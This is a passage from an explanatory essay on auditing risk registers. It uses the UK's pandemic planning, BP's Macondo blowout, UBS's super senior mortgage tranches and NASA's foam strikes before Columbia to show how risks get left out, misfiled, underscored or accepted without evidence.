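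The coronavirus scenario counts as absent from the register, because the measures planned under the influenza entry did not include the ones Britain came to depend on. Carrying out the planned measures in full would still have helped somewhat, because hospitals need more beds and employers need cover for sick staff in either pandemic.

Officials needed to describe a different event as well as raise the impact score for emerging diseases. The score was far too low, so it's reasonable to call the risk underscored, but 200 deaths was probably a fair estimate for another SARS. Raising the number without changing the description would have left an entry about a disease that spreads slowly, mainly in hospitals, with a death toll that such a disease couldn't plausibly cause.

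The emerging-disease entry had another fault, which an auditor would record separately. Between 2008 and 2019 the government's risk assessments repeatedly referred to contingency plans for an outbreak like SARS. The Herald reports that the inquiry asked for these plans several times and the government could not produce evidence of them. Hallett was not satisfied that they had ever existed.

The officials have a partial defense. The worst pandemic of the twentieth century, from 1918 to 1920, was influenza, and preparing for another was sensible. Hallett's phrase "the wrong pandemic" relies partly on hindsight, since an influenza virus could have arrived first. The rule that lets officials leave out a scenario resembling a listed one may also have encouraged them to stop at influenza. But the 2003 outbreak had already shown that new coronaviruses could infect people and cross borders. There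 may also be an older precedent in the pandemic of 1889 to 1894, which killed 132,000 people in Britain and which Hallett lists as either influenza or a coronavirus. That uncertainty makes it weak evidence that a coronavirus pandemic was likely, but a fair reason to doubt that only influenza could cause one.

### A test for broad headings

Northern Rock's directors had scenarios for liquidity and British officials had plans for a pandemic, but each record left out a particular event that needed a different treatment from the events it covered.

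An auditor can check whether an entry contains a scenario by trying to calculate something from it. She can't calculate anything from "liquidity risk", but from "investors buy none of our bonds and renew none of our loans for 90 days" she can calculate how much cash the bank would need and compare it with what the bank holds. To do this for any entry, she needs to know what happens, how large it is, how long it lasts and what else fails at the same time. If the owner of the entry can't supply these details, the entry names a risk without describing a scenario.

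She should then work backward from failure, because owners tend to describe events their organization would survive. At Northern Rock she would ask the treasury staff how many days the bank could pay its debts without borrowing from any market. If they answered 39, she would look for a scenario in which the markets stayed closed for 40 days. For an emerging disease she would ask how many new cases a day the contact tracers could handle, then look for an entry with more than that. Officials had an influenza entry on that scale but none for any other disease.

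This method could produce an endless list of scenarios, so she needs a rule for stopping. A new scenario gets its own entry if it requires an action that no existing entry does. A coronavirus pandemic qualifies because it called for mass testing and tracing, but a second strain of influenza that needs the same hospital beds and drugs does not. A long closure of every market also qualifies, because a bank can't prepare for it by planning to borrow elsewhere.

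When an auditor finds a gap, she should ask whether anyone considered the scenario and left it out. A good record of that decision includes the scenario, the person who rejected it, the date and the reason. She can check a reason such as "Our funding markets are independent of each other", for instance by looking at who lends in each market. If the only reason given is "implausible", she has nothing to check and should report the scenario as absent.

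Finally, she should ask to see every plan the entry mentions. The request takes one email, and for Britain's SARS plans it could have exposed the problem years before the inquiry did.

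## Was the danger filed under the right consequence? BP's Macondo well

The engineers who planned BP's Macondo well listed a well control problem in their risk register, a spreadsheet of 23 risks, and filed it under cost. According to BOEMRE, they could choose from eight categories of consequence: health and safety, environmental, reputation, cost, schedule, production, reserves and net present value. They used cost, schedule and production, and filed no risks under health and safety.

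Drillers control a well with mud, a dense fluid that holds back the oil and gas in the rock. Mud that is too light lets oil or gas push into the well, which drillers call a kick, while mud that is too heavy cracks the rock and leaks away. A crew can usually stop a kick if they notice it early, but one that gets out of control becomes a blowout. On April 20, 2010, the crew of the Deepwater Horizon, a rig that BP leased from the drilling company Transocean, was sealing the well so that the rig could leave. The cement at the bottom had failed. A pressure test showed a leak, but the crew mistook the result for a success and went on replacing the heavy mud with seawater. Oil and gas flowed up to the rig and exploded.

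### What the entry described

The engineers estimated that a well control problem would cost $1 million to $3 million, according to *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) by the Chemical Safety Board, a US agency that investigates chemical accidents. They based the estimate on their experience of comparable events and rated the impact "medium".

BP paid about $533,000 a day for the rig, according to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling's *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011), so the estimate amounts to between two and six days of lost rig time. That is a reasonable estimate for a stuck drill pipe, and the Chemical Safety Board concluded that the team meant something similar. It read the entry as describing a lost hole, presumably because of stuck pipe or leaking mud, both of which happened at Macondo before the blowout. A second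 entry covered uncertainty about the pressures in the rock. It implied a possible kick that the crew would control, and the team also rated it medium for cost.

On that reading, the blowout counts as absent from the register under the sorting rule. An auditor who saw only the words "well control" would probably say the blowout was scored too low, and might ask the team to raise the score of an entry about a lost hole.

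### What the category changed

BP's risk matrix required action on a medium risk only "where cost beneficial". The team accepted the well control risk on that basis and proposed no further action.

Suppose the chance of a well control problem was 10% and it would have cost $2 million, the middle of the team's range. The expected loss would be $200,000, or about nine hours of rig time, so a precaution that removed the danger entirely would fail BP's test if it took ten hours. Suppose instead that the entry had described a blowout costing $10 billion. Ten hours of rig time cost about $222,000, so the precaution would pay for itself if it cut the chance of a blowout by 1 in 45,000, even with no value placed on the crew's lives.

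The team could therefore have justified more protection under the cost heading if it had estimated the cost of a blowout. But the heading probably influenced which event the engineers imagined. An engineer estimating the cost of a well control problem is likely to think of lost days, and would be more likely to think of a blowout if asked whom the problem could kill.

Filing the risk under safety would also have given the team a reason to apply a stricter test. The Chemical Safety Board describes good practice for major hazards as continuing to reduce a risk until the cost of the next step is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. BP's rule for medium risks allowed the team to stop as soon as the cost exceeded the benefit.

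The category also affects who should own the entry. A cost overrun can belong to whoever runs the budget, but the owner of a blowout risk needs the authority to stop work and the willingness to pay for the delay. BP gave its staff mixed incentives to accept such delays. BOEMRE reviewed the 2009 performance evaluations of 13 people involved in Macondo and found that 12 of the evaluations measured cost savings. It found no comparable measure for safety, although the National Commission did find one. The 2009 evaluation of John Guide, who led the well's operations team, put safety first among his indicators but measured it by recordable injuries, which a crew can avoid for years while the chance of a blowout rises.

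### A blowout under the right heading

Transocean's own assessment of the Deepwater Horizon's major hazards shows that a company can identify the right consequence and still underrate the risk. Its staff listed a blowout and judged the consequences "extremely severe". They rated the likelihood as low because they knew of blowouts in the industry but none on this rig. A medium rating would have required a blowout on the Deepwater Horizon itself, which might have destroyed the rig.

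The combination was rated a medium risk, which required a review, but Transocean made no recommendations about it. The company's manual also called for updating the assessment, but according to the Chemical Safety Board, nobody had revised it since 2004.

If BP's engineers had filed the entry under health and safety but scored its likelihood the same way, they might still have rated it medium and done nothing. The case for blaming the category alone is therefore weak. Their choice of category is stronger evidence that they never asked what a loss of control could do to the people on the rig, a question Transocean's staff had at least asked.

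### BP's rules and the team's practice

BP's January 2009 standard on risk registers called for its businesses to list risks, plan actions, and look for places where workers had become accustomed to a risk or to weaknesses in the safety controls. BP's drilling rules also required a "documented and auditable" risk process for all drilling work. They recommended a web-based tool for it, but the Macondo team used its spreadsheet instead.

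BOEMRE presents this as a departure from policy, but the Chemical Safety Board explains it more fully. After an explosion at its Texas City refinery in 2005, BP had designed a new management system with more attention to major accidents. The drilling unit in the Gulf of Mexico was still switching to it, and managers did not plan to align the unit's risk practices with the company standard until June 2010. In the meantime the team used an older process, which defined risk as uncertain events that could affect "the delivery of well objectives". Under that definition, a team could easily see a blowout as a threat to the budget.

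People at BP had noticed the problem. A draft plan for the Gulf drilling unit, based on interviews with its managers, found that in many cases staff had left major hazards out of the registers and then not dealt with them as expected, and that no single person was accountable for the process. The Macondo team did not revise its register to fix the problem. After the accident, a former vice president of the drilling unit and a senior process safety engineer acknowledged that the older process fell short of the company's standard on safety impacts.

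### Ten months of changes

BOEMRE found that the team did no risk analysis with the register after June 20, 2009, ten months before the blowout. Guide, however, testified that the team used a register or "ledger" throughout drilling. He may have meant a different document, but the National Commission also found no sign that anyone used the register once drilling began.

The register's completion date is somewhat uncertain. The Chemical Safety Board wrote that the team completed it in the same month as the draft plan, which the Board's notes date to January 1, 2010. Even that later date falls before the Deepwater Horizon took over the drilling in February, and so before most of the events that should have prompted a review.

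Under BP's process for its wells, nobody had to revisit the recorded risks once drilling began. The process had five stages, and outside reviewers had to examine the plan before a well moved from design to drilling. There was no such review during drilling, and the team largely decided for itself whether to analyze a risk formally. Nearly every decision that the National Commission's lawyers thought might have contributed to the blowout was made during that stage.

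BP required a formal review of significant changes to a drilling plan. The team held only three such reviews after the Deepwater Horizon arrived, all about the depth of the well or the steel pipe lining it. The National Commission's lawyers concluded that the requirement covered departures from the approved well plan but not procedures, such as the one for sealing the well before the rig left. The team changed that procedure several times in the last nine days before the blowout without a formal risk analysis.

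On April 17, three days before the blowout, Guide wrote to his superior David Sims that last-minute changes had left the supervisors on the rig at their wits' end. "The operation is not going to succeed if we continue in this manner," he warned. He was complaining mainly about confused authority between engineers and operations staff. Still, this was a written warning from a senior member of the team, and nobody had a working register to record it in.

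The team kept its cost records up to date the whole time. BP's list of spending on the well had about 10,000 items, tallied by day, from $15 for a cargo box to the daily rent of the rig. Staff compared the time each task took with the fastest times on record.

### The seven late decisions

BOEMRE's investigation panel listed seven decisions from the final period of the work and judged that each cost BP less and used less rig time than the alternative.

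| Decision | What was at stake | Did it increase risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Use six centralizers instead of 21 | Centralizers hold the pipe in the middle of the hole so that cement can surround it | Yes |
| Skip the cement bond log | The log checks how well the cement has set around the pipe | Yes |
| Skip a full circulation of mud before cementing | Circulation cleans the hole and brings any gas at the bottom to the surface | Yes |
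| Run one long string of pipe instead of a shorter liner | The two designs leave different barriers against rising gas | No rating |
| Fit the lockdown sleeve after the pressure test | The sleeve fixes the pipe to the wellhead | Yes |
| Pump mud to a boat while replacing it with seawater | The crew found it harder to track how much fluid was leaving the well | Yes |
| Use leftover leak-stopping material as a spacer | The spacer keeps mud and seawater apart | Unknown |

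The last decision may have mattered more than its rating suggests. The crew declared the pressure test a success after watching the kill line, a side pipe, for 30 minutes and seeing no flow. Elsewhere in its report, BOEMRE explains that the leftover material was thick and hard to get flowing, which would have suppressed the pressure readings in that line. Nobody formally analyzed the substitution beforehand.

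The decision about centralizers shows how informally the team weighed these choices. Afterward, the engineer Brett Cocales wrote that "we'll probably be fine" and that Guide was right about the "risk/reward equation". He later testified that the phrase had no specific meaning at BP, and the panel found no such calculation. Guide had objected that the extra centralizers would take ten hours to install and might get stuck. He also told the National Commission that waiting for better equipment would have been risky because the hole had already been open for days. That is a fair argument, which the team could have tested in a formal assessment.

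The panel found no explicit statement by anyone at BP that the team had knowingly traded safety for money, and no evidence that any of the cost-cutting decisions had gone through a formal risk assessment. The National Commission's lawyers listed nine decisions that had increased risk, including some by contractors. They found that seven had saved time, and that it was unclear whether the other two had. By then BP had spent more than $142 million on a well budgeted at $96 million, and the work was at least 38 days late. Nearly everyone the lawyers asked denied feeling unusual pressure, but the lawyers thought it reasonable to infer that the overruns had affected decisions, consciously or not.

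Both lists are weaker evidence of bias than they look, because investigators picked the decisions after the well had failed. They did not list the occasions when the team chose the slower and safer option, so the lists can't show how often the team put cost ahead of safety. The missing assessments are a firmer finding, because BP's rules called for them and investigators could check whether they existed.

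### Two tests for an auditor

An auditor can start by counting the entries in each category. None of the 23 entries in the Macondo register was filed under health and safety, though everybody in the industry knew the operation could kill its crew. She doesn't need to know anything about drilling to find that strange. She should also ask for the blank template, because a printed copy may not show unused categories. The National Commission described the register as leaving out safety altogether, but BOEMRE's account shows that the category was available and the team did not use it.

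Entries about slips and falls can easily satisfy a count, so she should ask whether each entry could kill somebody and whether it could cause a large spill. For 23 entries, this takes an afternoon with an experienced driller. If either answer is yes, the team should describe that outcome and score it under its own heading, beside the cost. The entry's highest score should decide who sees it. She should then check whether the likelihood scale allows a high score for something that has never happened on the site.

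Her second test is to compare the date of the last review with a log of changes since then. At Macondo, the date alone would have misled her. BP's new management system required an annual update, so a register last reviewed on June 20, 2009 would not have been overdue until two months after the blowout.

She can build the log from records the team already keeps for other reasons, such as permit applications, daily drilling reports and staff changes. BP filed more than ten permit applications for the well. An auditor who visited on April 1, 2010 would have found that a hurricane had forced BP to replace the original rig. She would also have found that on March 8 the Deepwater Horizon's crew had missed a kick for about 30 minutes, and that the pipe had then got stuck, forcing BP to drill around the blocked section.

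For each change, the auditor would ask which entry the team had revised because of it. The March kick matters most because it was direct evidence of how quickly this crew would notice oil and gas in the well. BP did not investigate why the crew had taken so long, and the well control entry stayed the same. The auditor would have had almost three weeks to raise this before the crew missed the next kick.

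## Did the scores show the exposure? UBS and its mortgage securities

In the summer of 2007, the Swiss bank UBS held about $50 billion of American mortgage securities known as super senior tranches. Its traders had entered all of them in the books, but the reports that senior managers relied on barely showed them, because the bank's methods put their risk at about zero. UBS later wrote down their value by about $21.7 billion. According to the Swiss Federal Banking Commission, that was the largest part of the roughly $42.8 billion the bank lost on mortgage-related and similar securities in 2007 and the first half of 2008.

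BP's engineers had described the wrong event in their register. UBS had the relevant securities on its books, but its managers were using inaccurate figures to judge how risky those securities were.

### What a super senior tranche is

Suppose a bank securitizes several thousand subprime mortgages (loans to people with weak credit records), much as Northern Rock did with its home loans. It sells the bonds in ranked layers called tranches. When borrowers default, the lowest tranche loses money first, and each tranche above it loses nothing until the one below is wiped out. Rating agencies grade the tranches, with AAA at the top and BBB lower down.

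A collateralized debt obligation, or CDO, repeats the process with bonds instead of mortgages. Its managers buy tranches, often rated BBB, from many pools and sell new tranches backed by that collection. The super senior tranche ranks above all the others, including the CDO's other AAA tranches. Investors considered it almost free of risk, so it paid very little interest.

The figures below are invented. In each mortgage pool, the BBB tranche starts to lose money when losses reach 5% of the pool and is worthless when they reach 10%. The CDO holds BBB tranches from 100 pools. The lowest 40% of the CDO absorbs its losses first, and the other 60% is super senior.

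| Loss in every mortgage pool | Loss on the BBB tranches | Loss on the super senior tranche |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 0% |
| 7% | 40% | 0% |
| 8% | 60% | 33% |
| 9% | 80% | 67% |
| 10% | 100% | 100% |

The super senior tranche loses nothing when the pools lose 7% and is worthless when they lose 10%, so the commission wrote that a AAA rating on such a tranche cannot mean the same as a AAA rating on a government or corporate bond. The layers that protect the tranche can disappear quickly once the market starts to fall.

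The table assumes that all the pools do equally badly. If ten of them collapsed and the other ninety were fine, the CDO would lose at most 10% and the super senior tranche would lose nothing. The AAA rating therefore depended on mortgages in different places not going bad together, much as Northern Rock's funding plan depended on its markets not closing together.

### Why UBS held so many

UBS's CDO desk put CDOs together and sold the tranches to investors. Few outsiders wanted the super senior tranches at such low interest, so the desk kept them. The commission found that by the end of the mortgage boom, the business worked only as long as firms such as UBS, Merrill Lynch and Citigroup were willing to keep these tranches. Banks across the industry were supposed to be passing mortgage risk on to institutions better able to bear it, such as pension funds that don't borrow to invest, but they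 kept a substantial amount on their own books, as Kashyap, Rajan and Stein (2008) point out in *Rethinking Capital Regulation*.

According to the bank's own figures, quoted in Salmon's *How UBS Lost Money on Super-Senior Bonds*, UBS had bought $20.8 billion of the $50 billion from other firms, so it was not simply stuck with tranches it couldn't sell.

The desk wanted them because UBS lent to its own trading businesses on very favorable terms, which reflected the whole bank's AA+ credit rating, so even a low-yielding bond earned a little more than the desk paid to borrow. If that margin was a tenth of a percentage point (another invented figure), $1 billion of bonds would earn $1 million a year, and $50 billion would earn $50 million. The trade was therefore worth doing only on a very large scale. But a 1% fall in the value of $50 billion of bonds would lose $500 million, or ten years' earnings.

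### How $50 billion left the reports

UBS limited its trading risk mainly through value at risk (VaR), which it estimated from only five years of price movements, mostly from good years. Because the bank relied heavily on the AAA rating, it treated the super senior positions as "VaR neutral", meaning that adding more of them left the VaR figure about the same. As a result, a VaR limit could not restrict them and, according to the commission, they dropped out of key internal risk reports. Banking rules also required little capital for them.

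Senior managers saw positions only after hedges had been subtracted. For the largest group of super seniors, which UBS called AMPS, the desk bought protection covering the first 2–4% of losses, and sometimes more. It then "considered the position as fully hedged", according to UBS, as quoted by Salmon. The bank's analysts had concluded from past price movements that this much protection would cover any loss. The VaR figure was based on the same kind of evidence, so both controls would fail together if the past was a poor guide.

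A ceiling on the face value of the securities would have limited UBS's exposure even if the rating and the hedge were both wrong, but most of its business lines had no such ceiling. Staff approved the AMPS trades one at a time, and started only after the desk already held the securities. The commission thought UBS might have set a ceiling if it had reviewed the whole strategy as a new line of business. Staff were preparing such a review in mid-2007 but dropped it when the market collapsed. In March 2007, the bank's Group Risk Subcommittee had rejected a proposal for hard limits on the size of the balance sheet.

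### An illustration of the zero

The table below is illustrative and does not reconstruct UBS's accounts. It assumes that a desk holds $50 billion of super senior tranches, all with the same first-loss protection, and that whoever sold the protection pays in full.

| Fall in value | Loss before protection | Loss with 2% protection | Loss with 4% protection | Net exposure reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
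| 2% | $1 billion | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 4% | $2 billion | $1 billion | $0 | $0 |
| 10% | $5 billion | $4 billion | $3 billion | $0 |
| 40% | $20 billion | $19 billion | $18 billion | $0 |

UBS's actual write-down was $21.7 billion, about 43% of its position. It had hedged some of its super seniors in other ways and had not yet hedged others. The AMPS group accounted for about 63% of the super senior losses at the end of 2007.

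Netting is reasonable because managers need to know what exposure remains after hedging. But protection against the first 2–4% of losses on $50 billion covers only $1–2 billion, so the correct net figure in this example is $48–49 billion. The desk arrived at zero by treating that protection as if it covered all possible losses.

Even a complete hedge protects a bank only if the firm that sold it can pay. UBS had insured some of its CDOs with specialist companies called monoline insurers. It judged their soundness mainly by its own internal ratings. The commission found that UBS had ignored the chance that falling CDO values would weaken the insurers too, which would make the hedges most likely to fail when the bank needed them.

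UBS's top executives managed risk mainly through stress tests, which should have caught what VaR missed. But staff had rejected harsher assumptions as unrealistic. The bank had also not analyzed the risks specific to the housing market, according to *UBS report lists failures in risk management*, a trade-press summary of the bank's own account.

Under the sorting rule, the scenario counts as underscored. The desk had considered a fall in the value of its super seniors, since it had bought protection against one, but it assumed the fall would be tiny. With a larger estimate, the desk would have needed more of the same treatment (more protection or fewer bonds), so the scenario didn't need a separate entry. The British pandemic planners, by contrast, had a SARS scenario that required different measures from the ones they later needed.

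### The warnings, and what they left out

UBS's internal auditors came closest to identifying the problem. The bank launched an in-house hedge fund business, Dillon Read Capital Management, in June 2006 and closed it in May 2007 after losses on mortgage securities. When the Group Risk Subcommittee met to analyze those losses, the auditors mentioned that the layers beneath a AAA tranche of a CDO can erode suddenly. Investigators found no sign that anybody followed up on this.

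The remark was easy to miss because Dillon Read's strategies did not involve super seniors on any significant scale. To recognize it as a warning about the $50 billion, someone at the meeting had to know how much the investment bank held, and the risk reports didn't show that. The auditors didn't make the connection either. The commission noted that they had not warned about subprime securities in any of their many reviews of the investment bank, though they had repeatedly criticized its computer systems and approval procedures.

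In January 2008, the Swiss shareholder group Ethos (2008) asked UBS whether anyone had requested a special internal audit about subprime mortgages in 2006 or 2007. The commission's public summary mentions no such audit. The answer would help distinguish what auditors missed from what nobody had asked them to examine.

After the meeting about Dillon Read, the subcommittee asked for a "Deep Dive" into the investment bank's trading positions to see whether it was running similar risks. That was the right question, but the results arrived only after the crisis had broken out. Meanwhile, the desk kept adding super seniors in the second quarter of 2007, and its managers were thinking of asking for higher limits. If the subcommittee had frozen the positions until the review was finished, the delay would have done less damage.

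The bank's mortgage researchers published much worrying information about subprime loans, and gave investors a telephone presentation called "How Bad is 2006 Subprime Collateral?" They also doubted whether models could value the securities properly, and considered using a market index instead. Anyone on the CDO desk who read this work could have concluded that the housing market was getting worse. But the researchers did not expect AAA securities to take losses, so they did not warn about them. A trader could have agreed with the research and kept buying, expecting the lower tranches to absorb the losses.

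A press account on the website of the Swiss journalist Lukas Hässig describes a more direct warning. According to Hässig, managers heard as early as 2002 that the bank's mortgage positions were risky. Risk managers later proposed a rigorous stress test of its US securities, but the bank shelved their report because of internal disagreements. The commission found no evidence that the people responsible for risk control had recognized the danger and deliberately looked away. Both accounts could be true, because the risk managers could have proposed the test without knowing what it would show. If the report survives, its date and the reply to it would be better evidence than either account.

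### The bank's account and the regulator's

UBS published its Shareholder Report on April 18, 2008, two weeks after sending a longer version to the regulator. The bank's general counsel and internal auditors prepared the report with help from outside lawyers and accountants, according to Global Custodian's *UBS Issues Shareholder Report On Write-downs*. The auditors were helping to explain a failure that their own reviews had missed, so the passages about them are worth checking against other documents.

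In its report, UBS admitted that it had relied too much on VaR and credit ratings, and that its market risk controllers had not sufficiently "challenged" the CDO desk. It also wrote that its pay system gave staff too little reason to protect the bank's long-term interests. UBS was less critical of its strategy. Lanka Business Online quotes the report's conclusion that there was no "fundamental flaw" in the bank's objectives, although "in hindsight" the way managers carried out their growth plans had contributed to the losses. UBS went further when it announced its 2008 results, admitting that the risk controls that should have limited its exposure had "failed", according to *UBS admits Sfr20.9 billion loss for 2008*.

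The regulator's report of September 30, 2008 accepts the bank's explanation of the causes. It differs most on pay and on the law. On pay, the regulator reported only that it had found no evidence that managers knowingly took incalculable risks to earn bigger bonuses. That doesn't contradict UBS, since a pay system can encourage people to take risks they believe are small.

The commission concluded that UBS had neither correctly assessed nor adequately limited its super seniors and other mortgage securities. It called this "a grave omission" and a violation of the bank's legal duty of proper business conduct, but took no action against individuals. It accepted the lack of balance sheet limits as a legitimate business decision, although such limits would have restrained the desk whatever its risk models showed.

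The same report states that "no one could have foreseen" the practical implications of the crisis or its speed. That is consistent with a breach of duty if the duty was to know what the bank owned. UBS could have added up its super seniors and read the terms of its hedges without predicting August 2007, and the information for both was available while the desk was still buying.

Still, the finding that nobody could have seen the danger coming is too generous. The commission's report describes competitors that had begun to cut their mortgage exposure in the third quarter of 2006, and it records that UBS staff had considered and rejected harsher assumptions. The commission also admits that supervisors failed to recognize the danger in time, so the finding excused the regulator as well as the bank.

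### Asking for the gross figures

An auditor at UBS in early 2007 could have asked for a list of every type of security the bank held, sorted by face value, before subtracting hedges and regardless of rating. The super seniors would have been near the top, while the risk reports put them near zero. The auditor could have asked about the difference without having an opinion on American house prices.

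Gross figures, though, exaggerate exposure. In August 2007 UBS had 173.8 billion Swiss francs of positions that would gain if the US mortgage market rose and 66.1 billion that would gain if it fell. Some of these positions did offset each other. A manager who saw only gross totals would worry about harmless positions, so the auditor needs both the gross and net figures, and an explanation of the difference.

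Next she should collect every entry with a score near zero. She can set aside any whose complete failure would cost less than the amount that requires the board's attention. For the rest, she should find out what the low score depends on and calculate the loss if that assumption is wrong. If the score depends on a hedge, she reads the contract to see how much it covers and who has to pay. If it depends on a rating, she asks what would happen to the value if the rating fell.

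If the reason is that the bank could sell quickly, she asks for the names of likely buyers. UBS's desk was convinced it could sell its $50 billion of super seniors at short notice, but other large dealers were already keeping their own. The bank made a similar mistake with its liquidity reserve, which it kept for emergencies. Staff put part of the reserve into AAA securities they expected to be able to sell within a month, and UBS wrote down $1.99 billion on them.

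She should also compare each entry's size with its size a year earlier. If a position has doubled and its score hasn't changed, either the extra amount is harmless or the score doesn't measure it. Such entries need a size limit that doesn't depend on the score and a named person who must approve any increase beforehand.

The test works on a register without money amounts, because inherent risk is the gross figure and residual risk is the net one. Suppose the loss of oxygen to the invented hospital's wards has an inherent score of 20, and one reserve tank reduces the residual score to 4. The board sees only entries with a residual score of 15 or more, so it never sees this one. The auditor would list every entry with a high inherent score and a low residual one, and start by finding out how many hours the tank would last.

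## Was the risk accepted on evidence? Foam strikes before the loss of Columbia

Senior managers at UBS barely saw the super senior tranches in their reports. But NASA's space shuttle managers knew for twenty years that foam was breaking off the shuttle's fuel tank and hitting the orbiter, the winged part that carried the crew. They logged the foam losses, discussed them at formal reviews and eventually accepted the risk in writing. An auditor who found that acceptance would need to know what evidence supported it.

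The original specifications required the tank to shed no debris from its critical areas, apart from the normal wearing away of its surface in the heat of ascent. The designers could make the orbiter's heat shield fragile only because nothing was supposed to hit it. The shield had to withstand only impacts below 0.006 foot-pounds, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003). That is about the energy of a penny dropped from one foot.

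Debris hit the orbiter on every flight. On January 16, 2003, 81.9 seconds after Columbia lifted off, a block of foam struck the leading edge of its left wing. Spaceflight Now's *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Findings* gives the speed of impact as about 775 feet per second. The block weighed less than two pounds but carried roughly 15,000 foot-pounds of energy. Because it struck at a shallow angle, the wing absorbed only part of that energy, but this was enough to open a breach. When Columbia reentered the atmosphere on February 1, hot gas entered the wing through the breach and the orbiter broke up.

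### Twenty years of closed anomalies

The foam came from the left bipod ramp, a wedge of insulation shaped by hand over one of the fittings that joined the tank to the front of the orbiter. The table lists how NASA handled the main foam and debris events. NASA logged all but the last as in-flight anomalies. Flight numbers don't follow launch order, and Columbia's last flight, STS-107, came after STS-113.

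| Flight | What happened | How NASA dealt with it |
|---|---|---|
| STS-7, June 1983 | The left ramp lost a 19-by-12-inch piece | Closed the anomaly after repairing the orbiter |
| STS-27R, December 1988 | Debris from a booster rocket knocked off a heat shield tile | Closed it after changing the booster material |
| STS-32R, January 1990 | Foam loss extended into the left ramp | Closed it after making vent holes in nearby foam |
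| STS-45, March 1992 | Something gouged a panel on the right wing's leading edge | Closed it as unexplained, "most likely orbital debris" |
| STS-50, June 1992 | The left ramp lost a 26-by-10-inch piece | One office accepted the risk; another found no safety issue |
| STS-56 and STS-58, 1993 | Foam came off other parts of the tank | Closed both as "in-family" |
| STS-87, November 1997 | The orbiter took 308 hits | Closed it after trying changes over nine flights |
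| STS-112, October 2002 | The left ramp lost a 4-by-5-by-12-inch piece | Declined to log an anomaly |

After STS-7, the closing documents described the repairs to the orbiter in detail but did not mention correcting the foam loss. Each flight used a new tank, so replacing the orbiter's tiles could not stop the next tank from shedding foam.

STS-27R shows that NASA could fix a cause when it identified one. Engineers traced that debris to the nose cap of a booster and switched to an improved material. The flight had been a near miss, because the lost tile happened to cover a thick aluminum plate. The commander, Robert "Hoot" Gibson, later told the investigators that without the plate the heat might have burned through. The team that reviewed the damage recommended looking for design changes to eliminate sources of debris or limit the harm they could do.

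Engineers thought gas trapped under the foam expanded during ascent and popped pieces off, so in 1990 they made small holes near the ramp to let it escape. The ramp shed foam again in 1992, and the Integration Office, which was supposed to look at the shuttle as a whole, attributed the loss to "inadequate venting". Tests after the Columbia accident suggested other mechanisms may have been at work.

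The 1992 foam loss caused the largest area of tile damage in the shuttle's history to that point. Two days before the next flight, the Integration Office closed its anomaly by calling the damage an "accepted flight risk". Its reasoning, recorded in Hazard Report 37, the program's analysis of debris damage to the heat shield and windows, noted that the damage was shallow. The project office responsible for the tank closed a separate anomaly on the same event by declaring the foam loss "not considered a flight or safety issue". The shuttle flew again with these contradictory conclusions on file.

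The decision in October 2002 mattered most for Columbia. After STS-112, the group that analyzed launch photographs recommended logging the ramp loss as an anomaly, as NASA had done with every earlier ramp loss it knew about. The program's managers refused. Instead, they gave the tank project an "action", a lesser kind of assignment, to find the cause and propose a fix by December 5, although the next flight, STS-113, was due to launch on November 10. Managers later postponed the deadline until after Columbia's planned launch and return.

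If the foam loss had been labeled an open anomaly, it would have required an answer before the next launch. Because it was labeled an action, it did not, and it also did not have to come up at the next readiness review, where managers certify that a flight can go ahead. The review documents for Columbia's last flight don't mention the foam loss of three months earlier. Like a score in a risk register, the label determined who had to look at the problem and when.

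The investigators thought the launch schedule had probably influenced the refusal. If STS-113 had been delayed past early December, the space station crew it was bringing home would have exceeded a 180-day limit in orbit, and NASA would have missed a major construction date. The investigators inferred this influence, since nobody recorded the schedule as a reason. But NASA had grounded the whole fleet earlier in 2002 over another technical problem, despite the same schedule. Schedule pressure seems to have mattered most when managers already regarded a problem as minor.

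### The case for flying

On October 31, 2002, managers met to certify STS-113. The tank project presented two slides on the foam. The slides' reasons for flying included that foam loss had never been a safety-of-flight issue, the ramp's design had not changed, experienced workers had applied the foam, and a ramp loss was no more or less likely than before.

The investigators found that the design had changed, but an unchanged design would have been a reason to expect more foam loss. The workers' skill was no reason for confidence either, since equally skilled workers had presumably built the ramps that failed. If the chance of losing foam was "no higher" than before, it was still as high as on the flight that had prompted the discussion.

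NASA's safety office also estimated a 99% chance that the same area would not shed foam on the next flight. It had counted 61 flights, starting after the last ramp loss it knew of before STS-112, and had treated the left and right ramps as equally likely to fail, although investigators found no case of the right one shedding foam. One loss among the 122 ramps on those flights is 0.8%, which would explain the figure. If the office had counted only the left ramp, on flights with pictures good enough to show it, the four losses NASA then knew about would have given a rate closer to 6%. The investigators' later review of the pictures raised it to about 10%.

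A better estimate would still have covered only whether foam would come off. Managers also needed to know what a piece of that size would do to the orbiter, which was the more important question.

NASA's head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, questioned the tank project's wording and asked for a hazard assessment. Those at the meeting agreed to call the foam an "accepted risk" instead of "not a safety-of-flight issue". The new label was more honest, but no new test or analysis supported it, and nobody updated Hazard Report 37. Managers then certified the flight. Linda Ham, who attended the meeting and later chaired the team managing Columbia's last mission, reread the slides while Columbia was in orbit. "Rationale was lousy then and still is," she wrote to her superior, Ron Dittemore.

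### NASA's definitions, applied to foam

NASA had written definitions for these labels. A threat had to meet several conditions to count as an accepted risk, and the foam met at most one.

| Condition, in NASA's words | The foam record in October 2002 |
|---|---|
| "known and understood" | NASA had never established why the ramp shed foam, and the ramp had failed twice, to its knowledge, since engineers made the vent holes |
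| "cannot be completely eliminated" | Plausible for popcorn-sized pieces; nobody had shown it for the ramp, and the study of the cause was still open |
| "considered unlikely to reoccur" | Debris had hit the orbiter on every flight |
| "a tolerable threat" | Managers relied on earlier safe landings; they had no test of a large piece of foam against a wing panel |

An auditor could have checked the third condition without engineering knowledge. Under NASA's definition, a hazard that recurs on every flight cannot be an accepted risk.

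The same definitions describe an "in-family" problem as one "previously experienced, analyzed, and understood". Foam loss was familiar, but NASA had analyzed it poorly and did not understand it. The program could also approve an out-of-limits result as in-family, so a problem could carry the label because of an earlier approval, without any new analysis.

In January 2003, the contractor's engineers first classified the strike on Columbia as out-of-family. Three days later, a log entry compared the size of the debris to that of the debris from STS-112, and by January 22 a safety official had heard that the event was in-family. But the foam from STS-112 had hit a booster rocket, while the foam from Columbia's tank had hit the wing.

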